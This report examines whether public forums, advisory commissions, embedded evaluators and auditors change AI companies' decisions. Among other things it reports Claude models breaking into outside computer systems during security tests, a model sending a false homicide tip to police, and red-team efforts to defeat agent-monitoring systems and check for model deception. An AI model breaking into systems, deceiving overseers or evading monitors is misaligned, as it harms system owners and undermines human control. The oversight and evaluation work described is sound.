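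Anthropic had come closer to letting the public write the rules. It trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of principles that employees compiled. During training, a model compares two replies and picks the one that fits a principle better. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own.

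The organisers sought a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. But they accepted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and strayed off topic. This probably improved the answers but left out many people who know AI only through its effects on them.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per person. The voting software sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept only statements that had enough support in both. For example, they dropped both a proposal to put the common good ahead of individual preferences and its opposite. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it doesn't help where people disagree. After removing duplicates and unsuitable statements, the organisers rewrote the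 rest as instructions a model could use. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a test of stereotypes, especially disability and physical appearance. Both models' answers to political questions were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same set of requests, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those requests. Requests that better matched the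 principles might have revealed more differences.

Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution, but it did use part of it in a product. The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports that the company added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. No other consultation described here has such a clear link between the public's suggestions and a released model. Still, this was only one principle, and the constitution written by Anthropic's staff had 58 at the time of the experiment. The votes may not have persuaded Anthropic, since it had also seen the test results on disability. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how a model behaves, but Anthropic alone decided what to do with the result, both during the experiment and afterwards.

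In January 2026, the company replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document that explains its reasoning and acknowledges feedback from outside reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen names, including two Catholic clergymen: Brendan McGuire, a California pastor with a master's degree in computer science, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop trained in moral theology. They may well have raised questions an engineer would not have thought of. But the acknowledgements don't list the reviewers' objections or the passages that changed as a result, and there is no sign of a public vote like the one in 2023.

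### How a deliberative forum works

People who vote on a website or rank a few replies may never have thought about the subject. A deliberative forum gives participants time to think about it. The organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population and survey their opinions. Participants then read briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question a panel of experts. At the end, they answer the survey again.

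Meta has held several such forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta says the groups have 8 to 10 members, Stanford's software moderates their discussion, and participants can get help with internet access and childcare. This help matters because a forum that attracts only people with free time and a good connection does not represent the public.

The October 2023 forum on the principles that should guide chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Between the two surveys, the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. That is a net gain of about 18 people.

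*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) measures how information and discussion affected the views of members of the public who took part. Meta's executives did not take the survey, so the results cannot show whether they read the report or changed their minds because of it. Evidence of the forum's effect on the company has to come from what Meta did afterwards.

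Meta has published little about whether public consultations have changed what it does. Shortly before the 2023 forum results came out, a Meta manager told Democracy Technologies that the company was working out how best to use such input but that "the commitment is very real". Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that Meta's teams were reviewing the findings but did not promise that they would act on them. After the next forum, in October 2024, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab arranged to call past participants with that information, according to the lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

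Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, revised in March 2026, names no product that the company changed because of the forum's findings. It reports that 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users have control and know what is happening. They also preferred agents adapted to their own culture. Meta connects these findings to its plans for "personal superintelligence".

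Meta does credit an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality, with one change. The forum had more than 6,300 participants in 32 countries, and Meta says it "played a direct role" in the decision to offer mute assist, a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build public spaces in its Horizon virtual worlds. The feature is real but modest for so large an exercise, and Meta has not published what it had planned before the forum.

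In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and nonprofit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, which guards against a sponsor slanting the information. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, responded that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". If so, they gave the company no reason to do anything differently. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* repeats the findings but mentions no decision that followed.

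### The commission on OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit commission addressed a much bigger question, though not quite the one OpenAI had asked. OpenAI appointed it in April 2025, when, as Goldman (2025) pointed out, the company needed support for a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Its members included Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour and civil rights activist, and Robert Ross, who ran a large Californian health foundation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted recommendations on how its charitable work could better serve public institutions and neglected communities, with a focus on California, and gave the commission 90 days for a preliminary report. The members gathered views from community leaders and people who work directly with the public.

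*Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, July 2025) proposed new kinds of philanthropy, such as a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would help nonprofits use AI. It also urged that a nonprofit keep control of OpenAI, because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern. Newsday noted that the recommendations were not binding.

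OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control, as the commission asked, but it announced that decision in May, two months before the commission's report, so the report can't have changed it. The commissioners may have argued for nonprofit control in private that spring. They also called for the nonprofit to be independent, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board.

The recommendations on charity had a more visible result. Within days of the board thanking the commission, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofit and community organisations. It later named this the People-First AI Fund, echoing the report's title. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million from the fund to 208 organisations. OpenAI might have given away money without a commission, but the commissioners probably affected who received it.

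### Who chooses the question

A common objection to these exercises is that companies ask only questions whose answers will not hurt them much. The invitations mostly support this objection. Anthropic asked people to help pick rules for its chatbot. Meta asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. OpenAI selected requests that tested principles such as fairness, empathy and the limits on erotica. In each case the company had already decided to build the product and was asking how it should behave. In none of these exercises did a company ask whether to release a particular model or how fast to develop the next one.

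Meta's published criteria for choosing topics may rule out a question such as whether to hold back one model for three months so that hospitals can repair their software. A topic must be significant and difficult, and its possible solutions must affect a whole area of governance, "not just a single product". Anthropic and its partner removed statements about what the product could do rather than the values it should follow, which would have excluded some objections to building a more capable model.

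Companies have asked the public about contentious subjects such as political persuasion and erotica, so the objection is too strong if it means that they ask only about trivia. OpenAI also disclosed that it had rejected a popular proposal on political persuasion. The public is not always more cautious than the company, either. OpenAI's participants wanted more tailored political content than it would allow, and those at Meta's 2024 forum liked the idea of human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. But the companies had mostly asked participants to think as users, who can see what a feature would do for them. The translator's problem is that other people are using the product, and she can't raise that by answering a question about which reply is best.

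Companies also have practical reasons not to consult the public about a release. The decision can depend on confidential test results, and a competitor might launch before a forum could recruit its sample and meet. The OpenAI commission's 90 days were about as long as the delay the hospital adviser wants. A company could avoid these problems by asking for a general rule in advance. It might ask a random sample how long hospitals should have to prepare when a new model is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws, and what people would give up in return. Participants would need a good briefing on hospitals and computer security but no confidential information about any model, and the company would have their answer before it committed to a launch date.

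## Do resident evaluators and auditors change leaders' decisions?

A rule giving hospitals time to prepare would apply only when a new model is much better than its predecessor at finding security flaws. The company that wants to sell the model would usually measure this itself, and a resident evaluator could check the measurement. Like advisers, evaluators have no vote and can't stop a release. But an adviser mostly has to trust the company's briefing, while an evaluator with inside access can open the test records, question the people who ran the tests and compare the results with what the chief executive was told. Helen Toner had to ask for documents to learn which GPT-4 features the safety board had actually approved, whereas a resident evaluator might find this out during routine work.

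Evaluators may also publish their findings, so directors, governments and customers can read them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside testers have examined models through external interfaces before release, although many risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and said Anthropic would do so immediately. Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported a month later that both companies had sought significant control over publication when negotiating terms, because they worried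 that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would likely have discouraged staff from confiding in the evaluators.

Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described the company's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly that Anthropic removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic's other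 evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
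| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in one large training run, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce, a research group that investigates how AI systems behave | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
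| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to particular tasks falls short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

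Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date, and no document records this. OpenAI could keep the claim out of Apollo's report by declining to confirm it. But Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined, and how that limited the report's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

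### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that the company's models are probably not very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

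On October 20, METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

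Such limited ability stops being reassuring as models improve. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

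The two assessments also show that giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the evaluators did not change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and studied internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the METR staff had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything not already public, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. These broader terms may have applied because the work had begun in August.

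Inside access nevertheless revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's leaders could read the private version, so the public may have learned more from METR on this point than they did.

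### What changed afterwards

METR's work at Anthropic had its clearest effect before METR published any of these findings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a batch that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

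This is good evidence of influence because the original search is on record and Anthropic explains why it extended the search. Preparing the files for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, so METR did not need to persuade anyone. But the change was to an investigation and didn't require a chief executive to give up anything the company wanted.

Anthropic has also revised reports while METR was reviewing them. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by one model. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of another report to match the revisions covered in METR's updated review. The reviews may have prompted some of these revisions, but making a report clearer does not necessarily mean changing a decision about a model.

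There is less sign of a change in Anthropic's rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. According to Anthropic, the version that took effect on July 8 was still current on December 2, though six weeks is a short time to rewrite such a policy. Any later improvement in security or training would also be hard to attribute to METR's October review, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had announced changes to both in August, after the break-ins.

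At OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from another research group spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. METR reported in October that they found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring. Engineers can often repair such faults without asking the chief executive to choose between safety and a launch date. Neither company appears to have said that an evaluator's finding made it hold back a model. The four assessments at OpenAI have barely begun.

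### The delay at Anthropic

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the six weeks before the announcement, METR had called the company's case on misalignment far from adequate, and in the last four of those weeks it had estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The evaluators may have persuaded him, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

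Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. That reason partly fits METR's October review, which was mainly about alignment, not security. But Amodei had already argued publicly in September, before either assessment came out, that the industry should slow down, and his public position gave him reason to act whatever METR found. The summer's break-ins had also exposed problems with both security and alignment, and could have affected his general view even if no single incident caused the delay.

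Anthropic did postpone a training date, which METR's findings would support. However, METR's published conclusions were about the strength of Anthropic's evidence, and a company can respond to weak evidence by running more tests without postponing anything. Crediting METR with the decision would require evidence such as an internal plan from early October with a December start, and a later memo citing the review as a reason to start in January. Without such evidence, one can reasonably say only that METR may have strengthened a case Amodei already believed.

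The delay may also matter less than it appears. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also announced that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that stop people from misusing them. The hospital adviser would probably care more about this pause, which is close to what she would have asked for. But METR's two autumn reviews of the risk report dealt with misaligned models and automated research, not criminals using a model to attack a hospital, so there is even less reason to credit METR with this pause.

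Evaluators could still affect such decisions without changing anyone's mind about the risks. In his September essay, quoted in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". A chief executive who would wait if competitors also waited needs to know whether they have. An evaluator inside a rival company could confirm that a training run had not started, which might allow a delay that no company would choose alone.

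### Auditors by the end of the year

Until recently, each developer decided for itself whether to let evaluators in. On September 29, 2026, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with outside auditors or evaluators. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start checking those controls before the standards are settled.

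A deadline makes it harder for a company to postpone an audit indefinitely, but it does not give the auditor power over a release. The White House may be willing to go further on some matters. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, the president's AI task force said that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls this a striking claim of authority only weeks after the president endorsed voluntary oversight.

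Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which could give auditors something to measure companies against. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026) reports that they had discussed it before Amodei's September essay. They hope to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The outlet connects several people with the story, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, and Paul Christiano. If all three are advising the body, Rice and Prabhakar would bring long experience of government. Christiano knows the technology best, but he has already helped to oversee two of the three companies.

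The companies understand their models better than any regulator does, which is a fair reason to involve them in writing standards. But they could write standards they already meet. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought the two companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules.

### Evaluators from the same circle

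METR began as a project of the research centre that Christiano founded. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would have to decline the audit.

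METR's record is a partial answer. Its staff may have friends at Anthropic, and METR had a great deal to gain from good relations with the company, but they still concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Few people can tell whether a test of a frontier model has gone wrong, and most of them have worked at AI companies or know people who do. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise matters as well as their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Company staff may also speak more openly to somebody who understands their work.

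That answers the worry about rigour better than the one about breadth. Evaluators can share a company's assumptions about which dangers matter and still check its claims strictly. But people who doubt that powerful AI is possible are as unlikely to join METR as to join Anthropic. METR asks whether a model might escape human control, or how quickly AI is speeding up research. Nothing in these evaluators' published plans would lead them to ask how a new model affects the translator's income.

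Anthropic chose one evaluator from outside AI safety research. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that the consultancy will contribute its knowledge of how companies use AI. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture might well notice problems that safety researchers miss, such as mistakes in how a hospital's managers set up a new tool. But it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it knows the buyers of these systems much better than the people who lose work to them.

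### Access on the company's terms

Anthropic likens METR's staff to bank examiners, but a bank cannot send its examiners home, because the law gives them the right to be there. METR works under an agreement with Anthropic, and Gyges objects that the company can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Government testers can also depend on a company's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

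An evaluator who fears losing access can become less useful without lying, for example by asking for fewer sensitive files or choosing milder words in the summary.

METR has some protection against this pressure. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. By August it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so losing one company's cooperation would damage its research but probably not bankrupt it. METR also has the right to comment on redactions, so Anthropic would be embarrassed to remove a finding merely because it was unwelcome. Expelling METR would be even more embarrassing because Amodei publicly promised the access.

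But embarrassment may not be enough, because the companies still choose their evaluators. A company that disliked a harsh report could meet the Accord's deadline by hiring a more lenient evaluator. Companies with no evaluator on site would not face the bad publicity of expelling one.

Outside reviews can also come too late. METR's October review judged the risk as it had stood in July, but the hospital adviser needs a warning to reach the chief executive before a release. The staff now inside Anthropic could give that warning much sooner than a published report could. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

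## How should an outside advisory arrangement be set up and tested?

Outsiders' influence on a company's decisions depends partly on terms the company sets before they join. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts these terms into five choices: the group's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The paper defines an ethics board as any group intended to promote ethical behaviour at a company, so its analysis covers advisory councils as well as bodies with binding powers. It presents options and arguments rather than experiments, but later events at AI companies are relevant to several of the arguments.

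### Responsibilities

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs for such a group: advising the directors, overseeing releases and research publications, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers.

An outside group that advises directors is useful because most directors work part-time and depend on management for information, but it achieves little if they care mainly about profit. Overseeing releases gives the group a say while the company can still prevent harm, though it takes expertise and time. Helping to assess risks provides a second check, but staff may check less carefully themselves if they expect the group to catch mistakes. Reviewing risk management adds little at a company with a good internal audit team. Interpreting the company's principles works better if the company has published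 them, because outsiders can then hold it to them.

Having an outside adviser take reports from whistleblowers is promising. OpenAI's outside directors reportedly learned about an unapproved test of GPT-4 from an employee in a corridor. If employees had a trusted contact, directors would rely less on luck to hear such news. But a clumsy adviser could expose the employee she meant to protect.

No part-time group could do all six jobs well. The hospital adviser would be most useful on releases, if the company asks her whether and when to launch as well as how. A charter could ensure this by listing the decisions the company must consult on.

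### Legal structure

An external group is legally separate from the company and works under a contract. Meta, for example, funds a trust, which funds a company that hires the Oversight Board's members. Schuett and colleagues think this structure makes a group more independent and allows it to make binding decisions. One group could also serve several companies, which would suit a rule about giving hospitals time to prepare. But an outside group takes longer to learn how a company works, and few companies want to give up that much control.

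A group of employees can get information more easily than outside advisers can. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which seems to work this way, played a key role in the release of its protein-structure system AlphaFold. However, managers can disband an internal group, and its members may hesitate to oppose the people who promote them.

A company can still bypass an independent board, as Meta did in January 2025 when it loosened its speech rules without asking the Oversight Board. METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests that a company can combine some advantages of outside and internal review, since the evaluators work for a separate organisation but use the company's internal tools.

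### Members

The first appointments matter most, as Google discovered in 2019. Schuett and colleagues recommend giving a formation committee enough time to check candidates, then letting the group choose its own new members. This keeps the company from gradually filling the group with allies, though members may pick people like themselves. Public nominations, which the Oversight Board accepts, would help a little.

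Most of the groups examined had 10 to 20 members. A larger group can take more cases and include a wider range of people, but a smaller one can agree more easily. Executives may take senior people more seriously, but senior people are also more likely to belong to the executives' own circle. In MIT Technology Review's discussion of Google's council, the philosopher Patrick Lin complained that the council had only one philosopher and called for trained ethicists. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted companies to pay for reviews by the communities their products affect. A company could do both, using ethicists to examine arguments and people such as the translator to supply facts the ethicists lack.

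Pay affects who can accept an advisory seat, since an unpaid one is easier for a professor to take than for a freelance translator. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting and travel expenses, while Oversight Board members reportedly receive six-figure sums. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and the same rule would suit advisers who are supposed to speak for other people.

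Since the paper appeared, an Anthropic trustee has taken a senior job at the company, and a member of OpenAI's well-being council has probably joined OpenAI. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A similar rule for advisers might bar them from working for the company for two years after their advisory role ends. The company would lose some good recruits, but advisers would have less reason to use the role to seek a job there.

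### Decision-making

Voting rules can determine what advice a company receives. Axon's board voted eight to four against the Taser drone trial. That majority would have just met a two-thirds requirement, but a three-quarters rule would have left the board with no official position. A low threshold is better for a group that only advises, especially if it also reports the vote and the minority's reasons.

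An advisory group that can meet only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency. A fixed schedule may not be enough either. Irina Raicu told MIT Technology Review that the four meetings a year Google had planned were unlikely to affect products that changed so fast.

Binding decisions are more effective than nonbinding ones, but a company can still break its contract with an external group and pay the penalty. Schuett and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the directors can override the group's decision if they vote against it by the same majority that the group reached. Another compromise would let the group delay a release for a fixed number of days.

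Researchers writing in 2023 knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release, but its members are directors and its powers rest mainly on an agreement with state officials. Companies seem unlikely to give outside advisers a veto over releases unless officials press them to.

### Resources

A company that pays a group year by year can threaten to stop paying, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding. Meta put another $30 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2024, enough to fund it through 2027, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta can still decide not to provide more after that.

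Information is harder to secure. A company can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important part in a long report. Whistleblowers' accounts may be slanted against the company, so advisers need several sources. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board acknowledges that it relies on Meta to answer its questions and never gets as much access as it would like.

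An adviser should be able to ask for original records and send written questions to the staff who made them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material from its earlier review of an Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A small budget for independent tests would let the hospital adviser hire a security specialist. She would waste the money if she only repeated a test the company had already commissioned from a competent firm.

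### Timing and the agenda

Schuett and colleagues say less about when leaders should hear advice. OpenAI briefed its council on erotic chats only after Altman had announced them, so taking the advice meant publicly reversing a decision. A company could instead promise not to announce a launch date until its advisers have reported. This would avoid the commitment that is most embarrassing to break, though the company may already have made others, such as renting computers or telling investors to expect the revenue.

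The same problem affects safety tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before public release is too late for some risks, because the company may already be using the model internally. The hospital adviser should hear when early tests suggest that a model will be unusually good at finding security flaws, though she doesn't need to follow every training run. This warning might give hospitals months rather than days to prepare.

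A workable way to set the council's agenda is for the company to give the advisers a confidential list of major decisions due in the next six months and let them choose at least half the agenda items. If management sets the agenda alone, it can keep the council busy with minor matters such as the wording of alerts, while advisers working alone may spend their time on questions the company settled last year.

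### A written answer by a deadline

Requiring leaders to answer advice in writing makes it hard for them to pretend they never received it, though they can still reject it. Meta, for example, must answer the Oversight Board within 60 days. According to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, it checks each answer and calls it comprehensive only if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits Meta to action.

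A company can meet a deadline for responding to its advisers without making a decision. After Meta changed its speech rules in January 2025, its Oversight Board urged it to assess whether the changes could have "uneven consequences globally", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta answered in June, within the 60-day deadline, that it was assessing the feasibility of doing so. The table in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated a year later, still listed the same answer.

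For an AI release, 60 days could be longer than the time between the final tests and the launch. A better rule would require the person who decides on the release to accept or reject each recommendation before the launch and give a reason. That person could answer "still assessing" once, with a date for the next answer. In announcing its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, OpenAI promised regular check-ins but mentioned no duty to answer.

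### Publication and fixed terms

If advisers have the right to publish their advice, a weak answer from the company becomes embarrassing. But executives may also share less with them, and some advisers will write for the press rather than for the chief executive. One compromise is to keep the exchange private until the launch, or for 90 days if there is no launch, and then publish the advice and the answer together. The company could remove only material in categories agreed beforehand, such as details that would help an attacker.

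Readers also need to know whether anything important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. An advisory council could attach a similar statement without revealing secrets.

The company should publish the terms of appointment too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under. Readers can compare these with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

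An adviser whom management can dismiss at any time may keep quiet even if she has the right to publish. Members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only for a serious reason, such as misconduct, and never for a member's view on a case. But a fixed term gives little protection if the company can close the whole council, as Google did twice, so the contract would also have to keep the council in existence, and its money in a separate account, until the members' terms end. However, the company may then be stuck for three years with somebody who turns out to be lazy or badly informed, so a first term of one year might be wiser.

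### What advice costs

The most obvious drawback of consulting outside advisers is delay. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) quotes a critic who thought effective oversight of Meta would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster". Those aims conflict because larger groups usually take longer to agree. A company can limit the delay by giving advisers a deadline, after which it may proceed without them. It can also ask them for general rules in advance and save urgent meetings for cases the rules do not cover.

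Leaks are another risk. Anyone who sees a launch plan could pass it to a competitor or a journalist, and a leaked list of security flaws could help criminals. Two or three members could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises and tell the rest only what they need to know. Most advice does not require such files. The hospital adviser, for example, can estimate how long repairs take without knowing how the model works. A right to publish later should also reduce the temptation to leak, though it would not stop someone who thinks the public must know now.

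Advice can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. After an attack, the chief executive might say that the council didn't object, while the council says it was only advising. The written answer helps if one named executive signs it and states in it that the decision is theirs. Staff should finish their own risk assessment before the advisers see it, so that neither group relies on the other to do the work.

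Finally, advisers may know too little. Few people understand both frontier models and hospitals, and a member who spends two days a year with the company won't learn enough to become one of them. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting engineers to meetings, as Microsoft's internal ethics committee does, or letting members attend the meetings of particular teams. The company can also ask narrower questions. The hospital adviser may have a very good idea of how many hospitals could install a repair in 30 days, even if she can't usefully judge whether a model is safe. If she later advises on training methods, the company should give that advice less weight.

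### Recording the decision before and after

A company could follow all of these recommendations and still ignore its advisers. To test whether advice makes a difference, the chief executive can write down a decision and a probability before hearing it. The record might include a plan to release on March 1, an estimated 10% chance that a hospital with old software will be hacked within three months, and a willingness to delay if that estimate rises above 25%. After the meeting, the chief executive records all three again and restates the adviser's argument, and the adviser confirms that the restatement is fair. Someone who works for neither of them keeps both dated records and scores them once the outcome is known.

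A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and what happened:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

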